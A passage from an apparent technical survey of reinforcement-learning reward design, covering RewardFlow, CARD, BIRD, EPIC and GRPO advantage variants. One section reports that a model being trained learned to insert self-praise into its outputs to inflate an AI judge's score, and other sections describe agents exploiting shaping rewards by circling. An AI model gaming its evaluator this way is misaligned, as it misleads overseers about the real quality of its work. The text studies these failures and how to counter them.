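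An agent makes two attempts at a task with γ = 0.9 and five states: home page, search results, product page, wrong order and right order. In the first attempt, the agent follows a link from the home page straight to the product page, then places the wrong order. In the second, it goes through the search results to the same product page and places the right order.

The right order has a potential of 1 and the wrong order 0. The product page is one step from success, so its potential is 0.9. The search results and the home page are each two steps away, so their potential is 0.81. No single attempt followed the two-step route from the home page, which combines the direct link found in the first attempt with the final step found in the second.

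RewardFlow next compares each step's reward with the average for all steps taken from the same state. On the home page, the link's reward was 0.09 and the search's was 0, so subtracting the average gives +0.045 and −0.045. On the product page, the same subtraction gives the two orders −0.5 and +0.5. If RewardFlow then divides by the standard deviation, the positive values become +1 and the negative values become −1. Finally, it adds the ordinary GRPO advantage, which is −1 for every step of the failed attempt and +1 for every step of the successful one.

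| Step | Attempt | Reward | GRPO alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home page to product page | Failed | 0.09 | −1 | 0 |
| Product page to wrong order | Failed | −0.90 | −1 | −2 |
| Home page to search results | Successful | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Search results to product page | Successful | 0.09 | +1 | +1 |
| Product page to right order | Successful | 0.10 | +1 | +2 |

The direct link is no longer penalized for the wrong order, and the choice of order now gets the strongest signal. But dividing by the standard deviation also gives the small difference between two routes as much weight as the difference between success and failure.

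In ALFWorld, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with RewardFlow completed 75.5% of chores, compared with 49.2% for GRPO and 64.6% for GiGPO. GiGPO also compares steps from shared states, but it scores each step by what followed in its own attempt. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 67.4% with RewardFlow, 26.0% with GRPO and 37.8% with GiGPO. In one shopping test, RewardFlow only slightly outperformed GiGPO, with 62.7% against 62.0%. Building the graph and computing the rewards took at most 2.4 seconds per training step.

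Some of the advantage comes from cleaner data. In a separate comparison, giving GiGPO RewardFlow's method of matching states and removing invalid actions raised its score from 75.2% to 78.6%, while RewardFlow reached 82.8%. The step rewards can't replace the final outcome reward, since they gave a success rate of 7.0% when used alone.

If every attempt fails, all potentials are 0 and RewardFlow adds nothing. It can also credit lucky steps as progress, because it counts a route that succeeded once even if that route usually fails. RewardFlow also needs different attempts to pass through the same states. A web agent often returns to the same page, but two shifts in a warehouse with a million possible assignments would almost never share a state. Without shared states, there is nothing to compare each step with, and only the ordinary GRPO signal remains.

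### Slow binary rewards and self-praise

The Qwen Team tried several rewards for teaching its models to predict an environment's response. In one, a judge saw the real response and decided whether the current model or its starting version had come closer, giving a reward of 1 or 0. Training was slow because a single bit carries little information about what to improve, and the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible. In another, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. This reward barely worked. As predictions approached the truth, the judge could no longer tell them apart, and good predictions often earned nothing.

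Training with a more detailed reward converged steadily. A judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, and the reward was five times the average score. For some of the data, a program could also check the prediction and give it a score of 0 or 25. The team combined the judge's score and the program's in a ratio of 9 to 1.

The model then learned to insert self-praise, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", into the predicted output, which raised the judge's score without making the prediction more accurate. The part of the reward computed by a program countered this, because praise can't change the result of an exact check.

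Basing a tenth of the reward on the program's check doesn't by itself remove the incentive to add praise, however. Suppose a prediction fails the check and praise lifts its judged score from 15 to 20. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, it still rises from 13.5 to 18, while passing the check would have added only 2.5. The team therefore also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was predictable, so that praise there earned nothing, and hid the model's reasoning from the judge.

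## Testing and repairing a candidate reward

Training takes a lot of compute, so it is useful to reject bad candidate rewards early. A designer can first check that the code runs, then check that it scores stored successes higher than stored failures, and finally test it in a short training run.

### Checks before training

In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how often GPT-4's reward programs failed to run. The failure rate was 48% with Text2Reward, which asked for a single program and never revised it, 17% with Eureka, and 12% with their own system, CARD. CARD lists the available variables and their types in the prompt and runs each program briefly before training. If a program fails, CARD discards it and asks for a new one, because a language model told to fix an error may also change the reward's logic.

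Newer models given complete instructions seldom make such errors. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang and colleagues described every variable and action of a grid world to three models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 wrote 156 reward programs, none of which were rejected. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 80 valid programs and 29 invalid ones, mostly because the checker couldn't find the function or the code imported a forbidden library.

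A program that runs can still reward the wrong behavior. CARD therefore stores attempts from earlier training runs and calculates what each would earn under the new reward r. In the strict version of the test, r passes if

$$\min_{\tau\in\text{successes}}\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\;>\;\max_{\tau\in\text{failures}}\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$$

where |τ| is the length of attempt τ. Every success must earn more per step than every failure. In practice, CARD requires only that the reward get more than 80% of the order right. If a reward fails, CARD skips training and asks the language model for a revision, showing it how two of the stored attempts scored. On a door-unlocking task, this feedback led the model to add a large reward for finishing, and the success rate rose significantly.

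CARD averages reward over steps because episodes often end at success, so failures last longer and can collect more reward in total. But averaging can also hide a serious flaw. In the warehouse example, a bonus of 0.02 per step for carrying a parcel makes driving in circles the robot's best policy. Delivering after 20 steps earns 1.18, or 0.059 per step, while circling for 200 steps earns 1.73, or 0.009 per step. The reward therefore passes the test, although comparing totals as well would reveal the problem.

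With one first draft and two revisions per task, CARD did about as well as or better than expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 simulated robot tasks. It used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. However, the ranking test needs stored attempts that include both successes and failures. No attempts are stored in the first round, so CARD trains on its first reward without this test.

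The test can also be too easy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which introduces the BIRD benchmark, describes a similar check that compared an expert's attempts with random behavior. It rejected none of about 600 candidates, so the researchers dropped it. Claude Opus 5, which wrote those rewards, presumably seldom writes one that scores random behavior above an expert's. Comparing the expert's attempts with ones that narrowly fail would make the test harder.

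### Warning signs in a short run

Wang and colleagues next train a policy for 500 attempts under the new reward and apply three rules to the result.

| Warning | Average reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward without success | Above 0.5 | Below 20% |
| Too little signal | Below 0.1 | Below 10% |
| Success has leveled off | Any | Between 10% and 70%, and up by less than 5 points, after more than 1,000 attempts |

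The language model gets the warnings, the measurements and its previous code, and writes a revision. This happens up to three times, stopping early if the success rate reaches 95%. A new policy then trains on the final reward for 3,000 attempts. The third rule needs more than 1,000 attempts, so it could never apply in the earlier 500-attempt runs.

The first rule targets what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One draft reward for the 8×8 DoorKey puzzle gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

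Another draft for the same puzzle rewarded the agent for every step on which it held the key, and the agent succeeded 29% of the time in the short training run. The first revision removed that reward and instead rewarded the agent for getting further across the grid, which raised the success rate to 67%. The second gave larger bonuses for the key and the door, and the rate rose to 78%. The final version dropped the continuous exploration bonuses and penalized the agent for staying in one place for 60 steps. After full training with this version, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

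The table gives average success rates over ten repetitions on five MiniGrid puzzles. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the drafts and the repairs.

| Puzzle | Success reward only | First draft | After repair | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
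| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Repair helped most in puzzles with clear intermediate steps, such as finding a key. In LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent did best with no extra reward. On three harder puzzles, none of the rewards raised the success rate above 8%.

The rules can also give false alarms. Wang and colleagues tried them on two simulated running robots whose environments don't define success. The program recorded a success rate of 0% alongside rewards of around 2,000, so the first warning appeared in every round and the language model kept removing useful terms. Checking whether the reward was still rising stopped these false alarms but brought no clear gain. For one of the robots, Hopper, the real problem was too little training. With the default reward and the same total number of attempts, it earned 882, compared with 525 after the repairs.

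### How much the diagnosis contributes

The repaired rewards had advantages over the first drafts, including more training attempts, more calls to the language model and more advice in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested these advantages separately.

| Method | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Full repair | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Success reward only, with 4,500 attempts | 4.7% | 12.9% |
| First draft, with 4,500 attempts | 57.9% | 54.8% |
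| Best of three first drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision from the measurements alone | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision from the measurements and a general list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |

Extra training doesn't explain the gain, although it did help the first drafts on KeyCorridor. The general list of mistakes, which is the same for every reward, may account for much of the gain. Adding the specific warnings raised the averages by another 10 and 16 points, but differences of that size could be due to chance. On DoorKey, picking the best of three drafts did nearly as well as the full repair.

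In the strictest test, the first drafts also came from a prompt with the full description of the environment and the general advice. Each repaired version started from one of these drafts, so the two differed only in the revisions.

| Model | DoorKey, first draft | DoorKey, repaired | KeyCorridor, first draft | KeyCorridor, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
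| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for six tests. This is weak evidence against repair, though, because the test had little power. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four of the ten repetitions improved and six stayed the same. When only four pairs differ, the smallest possible p-value in this test is 2/2⁴, or 0.125, and the correction multiplies it by six to give 0.75, so even large improvements in those four repetitions could not have been significant.

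A better first prompt clearly leaves less to repair, but we can't tell from ten repetitions how much the revisions add. A small search with the same budget but no diagnosis also did well. In this search, Haiku wrote two drafts and then two revisions, and the best of the four succeeded 98.4% of the time on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Both rates are higher than those of Haiku's diagnosed repairs, but again the differences are not significant.

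Wang and colleagues also removed the rules one at a time, with three repetitions each. Removing the rule for reward without success raised the KeyCorridor result from 71% to 100%, which suggests that the rule was triggering harmful revisions. But the result fell to 18% without the rule for leveling off, which could never have applied. A 53-point drop after removing an inactive rule means that averages of three repetitions are too noisy to show which rules help.

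Repair should matter most where the result depends mainly on the reward. To measure this dependence, Wang and colleagues trained five language-model rewards with five random seeds each. On DoorKey, the choice of reward explained an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with a 95% interval from 66% to 100%. On Hopper it explained only about 7%, again with a wide interval. A designer should try more rewards on a task like DoorKey, but may do better to improve the training on one like Hopper.

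### When the best reward changes during training

A short run from scratch shows which reward suits an untrained policy. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same reward stays best as the policy improves. It pauses training, copies the policy along with its critic and optimizer, and trains each copy briefly under a different reward. It then compares the copies using the same measure of success. All the copies start with the same skills, so luck in early exploration can't favor one reward.

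They did this with three rewards for a simulated robot arm that opens a cabinet. At the first checkpoint, the winner's lead was tiny, and repeating the comparison often produced a different winner. At the second, one of the other two rewards won every time when the copies trained for 200 or 400 updates, but the third reward won when they trained for only 50.

Wu and colleagues then trained policies on an easy, frequent reward for a short warm-up before switching to one closer to the real task. Over eight repetitions, the average peak success score was 0.389, compared with 0.215 for the second reward alone, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.305). At the end of training, the scores were 0.163 and 0.022. Training longer on the second reward alone, to match the extra training used for the comparisons, raised its peak to 0.339, but its final score was still 0.019. Switching may therefore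 help mainly by letting the policy keep more of what it learns.

The length of the warm-up matters too, since one twice as long reached a peak of only 0.233. With rewards written by a language model, the short warm-up raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 for one set of candidates, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 for another. Every schedule reached the maximum score on a ball-balancing task, and every method failed on a cube-stacking task, so these results can't be used to rank them.

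A reward that does badly in a 500-attempt test may be worth testing again from a more capable policy. The computation required grows with the number of checkpoints, the number of rewards and the length of each test. Comparing three rewards at four checkpoints for 200 updates each takes 2,400 updates, so testing at several checkpoints suits a short list of candidates.

### BIRD's comparison of whole methods

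The most direct way to test a reward-design method is to run it against others under the same conditions. BIRD compared six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. All six used Claude Opus 5 to write the rewards, and within each group of tasks they used the same training algorithm. Most searches had five rounds of eight candidates, but CARD trained only four policies per search and ran on only 15 of the tasks.

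REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. RDA, which ranks policies with a vision-language model, did best on the fourth. No other method consistently beat the rest. CARD had a tenth of the training and did worse than the others, but by less than one might expect.

The researchers also tested 30 separate design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

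- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking candidates by task success
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

Even if none of the 30 had any effect, about one would look clearly helpful or harmful by chance. Four clearly helped, which is more than expected by chance, though one could still be luck. Many plausible ideas showed no clear benefit, including keeping 16 candidates alive, giving tips on reward design, and reporting each reward term separately. Reporting the terms separately did help in the original Eureka experiments, which used GPT-4. Claude Opus 5 may benefit less from it.

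The researchers then tried 24 variations on RDA, using four tasks on which the published methods still had room to improve. The resulting method, ERA-U, makes five changes to RDA. The language model describes its idea before it writes the code. Training keeps the policy version that scores highest on the reward used to train it. The judge scores policies on a continuous scale and receives simulator measurements along with the images. A new reward replaces the current one only if it does better. A second version, ERA-S, ranks candidates by the environment's success signal, or by its reference reward if it has no success signal, instead of by the judge's score.

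The researchers compared every pair of methods on each task and turned the wins into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, and their order didn't change when the researchers left out the seven tasks they had used during development. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA, but ERA-U's lead over REvolve is less certain. Of the 20 tasks where the methods' scores differed, ERA-S had the highest average on 9, ERA-U on 3, and older methods on 7. The two ERA versions tied for the highest average on the remaining task.

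BIRD expects a longer search to improve on these recipes. It also didn't vary the language model, so a weaker one might need some of the choices that made no difference here.

### EPIC and closeness to the reference reward

Another way to check a reward is to compare it directly with one that people already trust. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure for this called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It requires no training and ignores differences that can't change the best policy, namely potential-based shaping, constant shifts and positive scaling.

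EPIC first removes any shaping from each reward by calculating

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state of one step. The capital letters stand for random states and actions, and the expectation averages over them.

Suppose a warehouse reward consists only of a potential-based bonus, with a potential of 0.5 for carrying a parcel and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, picking up a parcel earns 0.495. If the random draws include both states equally often, the formula gives 0.495 − 0.250 − 0.2475 + 0.0025 = 0, correctly removing the bonus.

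EPIC then finds the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps, and converts it into a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71, and exact opposites 1.

BIRD used EPIC to test whether repeated revision brought rewards closer to the reference reward. It tested four methods on 14 tasks, using steps from a competent policy. On the ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm exercises, the best rewards were at a distance of about 0.2 or 0.3 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. However, the rewards moved slightly further from the reference over five rounds of revision. The distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose significantly in 10.

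Closeness to the reference reward also failed to predict benchmark scores. Across tasks, the correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on the other four tasks. One likely reason is that EPIC assigns zero distance between a reward and the same reward with helpful shaping added, although an agent may learn much faster from the shaped one. The experiment also compared rewards on steps from a competent policy, while a new policy learns from clumsy attempts. Even a perfect copy of the reference reward may not be the best reward for training. The simulated animal, for example, did better when its reward penalized thirst.

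EPIC may still be useful for spotting large errors. In a maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, two learned rewards within an EPIC distance of 0.07 of the true reward produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. Two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, produced very poor policies. Most of BIRD's candidates were fairly close, so EPIC had less difference to detect.

Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on how much return an agent can lose by optimizing one reward instead of another, and the limit shrinks as the EPIC distance between the two rewards shrinks. But *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's kind is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't ensure that the loss is small compared with the gap in return between the best and worst policies.

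### Watching what the policies do

All these comparisons rely on benchmark scores, which can miss what people want. Two of BIRD's researchers therefore rated 257 short videos of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged whether each robot completed its task and, for most videos, whether it moved naturally.

| Group of tasks | Correlation between completion ratings and scores | Average score | Average completion rating |
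|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (caring for a person) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (humanoid robot) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The weak correlations have different causes. In Assistax, success depends partly on contact that is hard to see, so a robot arm that hovers in the right place can look more successful than it is. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

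In HumanoidBench tasks that required a robot to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward needed for success. Raters found all nine unnatural, with frantic flailing instead of normal movement. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much reward, so the reference reward itself allows such behavior and the training algorithm isn't the only cause.

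The two raters agreed more about completion (a correlation of 0.83) than about naturalness (0.54). Both were authors on the paper, and two people can't represent everyone's preferences. But the finding that the humanoids moved unnaturally is fairly reliable, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

Using a vision-language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 5 was about as close to the benchmark score as the human raters were on low-scoring policies, but on high-scoring ones its average error was about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.23 for people. A search that relies on such a judge may therefore fail to distinguish good policies from excellent ones. Showing the judge measurements such as speed and contact force should help it detect errors that images can't reveal.

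### Checks when most actions go untried

None of these studies used a large set of discrete actions. Wang and colleagues' main tests had seven actions, and the other experiments used robots with continuous motor commands. Every check would need some changes to handle a million possible assignments.

CARD's ranking test would need successes from somewhere other than the untrained scheduler, such as records of shifts run by human dispatchers. It would also need failures that resemble those successes. Even then, it could check the reward only on assignments that appear in the records.

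The designer might learn very little from a short run. If an untrained scheduler succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts have only about a 5% chance of including a success. A sparse reward would then trigger the warning for too little signal, and a generous one would trigger the warning for reward without success, even if either might work with more training. Starting from a policy that has learned from dispatchers would make the comparison more informative, as would testing first in a warehouse with ten robots and ten orders.

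EPIC has a similar problem with coverage. If it samples all steps equally often, the bound on worst-case loss in Gleave's theorem can grow in proportion to the number of actions, so going from seven actions to a million could make it about 143,000 times looser. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike their training data, where their values may be inaccurate. With a million actions, almost every random assignment could be unlike the training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies the related problem of comparing rewards when only a few of the possible steps are available.

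Gleave and colleagues built a reward to show how a sample of steps can fail to reveal an error. It matched the true reward except near one remote spot in a maze, where it was higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on steps from a random policy and almost 0 on steps from an expert. Mixing the two kinds of steps raised the distance to 0.397, because the agent then got around a wall in the maze and wandered. Policies trained on this reward did very badly, as the distance on the mixed steps would suggest.

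Testing the reward on a mixture of random and expert assignments could still miss a rare error in the warehouse. To have a 95% chance of finding one of the 10 assignments that the reward scores too high because of a broken scanner, a designer would have to check about 300,000 at random. When the reward is a short program, it is easier to calculate it for every assignment in a given state, which may take only seconds, and inspect the assignments with the highest scores. But this won't find good assignments that the reward scores too low, or tricks that take several steps, such as canceling an order and assigning it again. Finding those tricks still requires a training run and someone to watch what the scheduler does.

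## Turning rewards into group-relative advantages

GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to train language models on mathematics, replaces PPO's critic with a comparison between attempts at the same task. The details of this comparison affect which tasks, answers and parts of a combined reward influence training most.

### One success in eight attempts

For each task, GRPO goes through four steps:

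1. The current policy makes G attempts, and each attempt i earns a reward R_i.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward μ from each reward.
3. It divides each difference by the group's standard deviation σ, which gives the advantage A_i.
4. It uses A_i in PPO's clipped update for every action in attempt i.

*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) writes the calculation as

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon_A},\qquad \ell_i=\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

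where ρ_i is the attempt's new probability divided by its old one, ε is the clipping limit (often 0.2), and ε_A is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training increases the average of ℓ_i over the group, usually minus a KL penalty. Many implementations calculate ρ for each token separately.

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right once, for a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.331. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct attempt an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = +2.65 and each wrong attempt an advantage of −0.125/0.331 = −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token Hidden Reward* that pass/fail rewards give an advantage of √((1−q)/q) for a success and −√(q/(1−q)) for a failure, where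 q is the share of attempts that succeeded. With four successes in eight, the advantages are +1 and −1.

For the warehouse, a simulator would have to replay the same shift eight times. If only one replay finished without a late order, all 10,000 assignments in that replay would get an advantage of +2.65.

### Removing the divisions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It doesn't divide by σ, so the correct attempt in the example gets +0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. Standard GRPO also divides each attempt's loss by its number of tokens, which favors long wrong answers. A wrong answer's −0.38 comes to −0.0038 per token over 100 tokens, but only −0.00038 over 1,000. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum length.

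When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with standard GRPO, its answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO stopped this growth and made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. Lengthening answers are therefore weak evidence that a model is learning to reason more deeply. Algorithms with a critic can have the same flaw, since all five open-source versions of PPO that Liu and colleagues checked also divided by answer length.

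The division by σ has a subtler effect. Verma warns that it inflates the advantages in a group split seven to one. This is true of the one unusual attempt, but not of the group as a whole. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that, with pass/fail rewards and before any clipping, a group's total update is

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

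Here k is the number of successes, and s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average gradients of the log-probability for the successful and failed attempts. The difference s̄₊ − s̄₋ is the direction that makes successes more likely relative to failures. Without dividing the advantages by σ, this difference would be multiplied by σ² instead of σ.

For one success in eight, the multiplier is 0.33 with the division and 0.11 without it. For four in eight, it is 0.50 and 0.25. Evenly split groups have the largest multiplier either way, but it is only 1.5 times that of a group with one success when the division is used, compared with 2.3 times without it.

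### The objective behind the division

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what GRPO maximizes when rewards are pass/fail. Let p be the policy's success rate on a task. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update pointing along ∇p, the gradient of the success rate. The standard deviation of a pass/fail reward is √(p(1−p)), so for large groups the division gives

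$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big)$$

GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over the training tasks, where p is the success rate on a task, while Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of p. Davis and Recht also show that training only on the correct answers, a method called rejection sampling, comes close to maximizing the average of log p. The table shows how much each objective gains when the success rate on a task rises by one percentage point.

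| Method | Objective | From 1% to 2% | From 50% to 51% | From 98% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | p | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 0.083 | 0.020 | 0.083 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 0.693 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

GRPO weights a point gained on a very hard or very easy task about four times as heavily as one gained on a task of medium difficulty. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias.

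Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain success rate. A policy flexible enough to solve every task would maximize all of them by always answering correctly. The choice matters when the policy can't learn to answer every task correctly, or when training stops before it does.

The effect may also be smaller in practice than the formula suggests. Bay and Yearick used the success rates of a Llama model on 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate the share of the total gradient that came from problems the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. With very large groups, the division raised this share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, it raised the share only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because most groups on such problems have identical rewards and so add nothing to the gradient.

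Evidence on which version trains better is mixed. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of problems reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Each problem had its own single parameter, so nothing learned on one could help with another. Removing the division also cuts every update by at least half, so part of the gap may come from slower training if both versions used the same learning rate. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that removing the division improved scores by 0.06 on average when training Llama-3.1-8B to express its uncertainty accurately.

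Neither version provides much training signal on tasks that rarely produce a mixed group. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used groups of eight, the hardest tasks contributed to an average of 2.1 updates per run, compared with 5.3 for easy tasks. When a hard task did contribute, the division scaled up its contribution slightly more than an easy task's.

### Conditional bias in the remaining groups

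The group average μ is an estimate of the true success rate p. It is an unbiased one: over all the groups a policy could produce, the average of μ is exactly p. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, study what happens after the groups with identical rewards drop out. Their results imply that the average baseline among the remaining groups is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu\mid\text{mixed group}]=\frac{p\,(1-p^{G-1})}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

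For a true success rate of 0.1 and eight attempts, about 43% of groups contain no success and have a baseline of 0. The other 57% must have an average baseline of 0.1/0.57, or 0.176, for the overall average to be 0.1. Every mixed group overstates the success rate here, since even one success in eight gives a baseline of 0.125. On easy tasks, mixed groups understate the success rate on average, and a true rate of 0.9 gives an average baseline of 0.824.

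Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers to hard tasks get too little credit. Without the division by σ, a success at p = 0.1 should have an advantage of 0.90, but in mixed groups it averages 0.79. Almost all of this shortfall arises because the group average includes each attempt's own reward. This shrinks the average advantage to 7/8 of its true value across all groups of eight, mixed or not, and 7/8 of 0.90 is 0.79. As Bay and Yearick note, a slightly higher learning rate makes up for this factor. Keeping only mixed groups mainly affects failures, lowering their average advantage from −0.09 to −0.17.

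The selection also doesn't change the direction of the average update. Groups with identical rewards contribute nothing to it, so leaving them out changes only its size per group. If the trainer replaces them with new mixed groups, the average update per group for a task with a 10% success rate is 1/0.57, or about 1.8, times as large as it would be without selection. On a single task, and without the division by σ, the bias in the baseline therefore has the same effect as a different learning rate.

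The correction that Yang and colleagues propose, HA-DW, changes the weights of successes and failures. It keeps a running estimate C of the model's overall success rate and multiplies each advantage by

$$\lambda\,e^{\pm|\mu-C|}$$

where λ is a constant. The sign is positive for successes on tasks harder than C and for failures on easier ones, and negative otherwise. If λ is 1 and C is 0.5, a group with one success in eight has |μ − C| = 0.375. The success goes from +2.65 to +3.85, and each failure goes from −0.38 to −0.26.

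The researchers added HA-DW to GRPO and two related algorithms, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points across all nine combinations of model and algorithm. For Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, it rose from 46.5% to 48.7%, and average accuracy on two programming tests rose from 64.2% to 66.8%. On one of the mathematics tests, the gain came almost entirely from the hardest problems. Fixing C at 0.4 instead of updating it still gave an average of 48.1% in mathematics, so most of the benefit there doesn't depend on tracking the model's progress.

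These gains are good evidence that extra weight on rare successes helps, but they don't show that a biased baseline was limiting training. HA-DW both corrects the baseline error and changes how much each kind of task counts, so either change could explain the gains.

### Why rare correct actions may gain little

A task can also have several correct answers, some much less probable than others. GRPO gives them all the same advantage when they appear in the same group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) found that the improbable answers still gained very little probability.

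One study used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, sampling 32 attempts per theorem. Training made the model more likely to prove a theorem within 1 to 16 attempts, but with several hundred attempts, the trained model proved fewer theorems than the original. Training usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already probable, but almost never raised the probability of the least probable ones.

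Those improbable proofs matter most when a user can make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1−p)^N. Suppose training multiplies p by 1.2, the usual clipping limit. For a theorem with p = 1/2, the single-attempt success rate rises from 50% to 60%, but the chance of success within 512 attempts was already almost 100%. With p = 1/512, the single-attempt rate barely changes, while the chance of success within 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%.

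He et al. reproduced the problem in a toy task with 128 actions. The state s is a list of ten numbers, each action a has a hidden list v_a of the same length, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the product s·v_a reaches a threshold. They trained a small network for 200 steps with a threshold of 1. Its rate of success within 32 attempts rose at that threshold but fell at thresholds of 4 and 5, which far fewer actions can reach. This test is partly unfair to GRPO, because training at a threshold of 1 gives no extra reward for actions that would also pass at 5. But as in the proofs, probability rose mostly for actions that were already likely.

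He and colleagues suspect that GRPO's bias toward probable answers comes from how the optimizer improves the objective, since the objective itself doesn't explicitly favor them. A policy with one parameter per action shows how this can happen. Suppose that 2 of 128 actions are correct, with probabilities of 20% and 1%, and the other 126 share the remaining 79% equally. By Mei's formula, the gradient is 20 times larger for the first correct action than for the second. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.4, one update raises the first action's probability by 5.2%. The second action's probability falls by 0.9%, even though the action is correct, because the probabilities must add up to one. The probability of each wrong action falls by 1.3%.

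The remedy is called an unlikeliness reward. It ranks the attempts in a group by probability, from 0 for the most probable to G − 1 for the least, and reduces the reward of the probable successes:

$$r_i=R_i\Big(1-0.25\cdot\frac{G-\mathrm{rank}_i}{G}\Big)$$

If only the most and least probable of eight attempts succeed, their rewards become 0.75 and 0.97, respectively, and their advantages change from 1.73 each to 1.42 and 2.00. Failed attempts still earn 0, however improbable they are.

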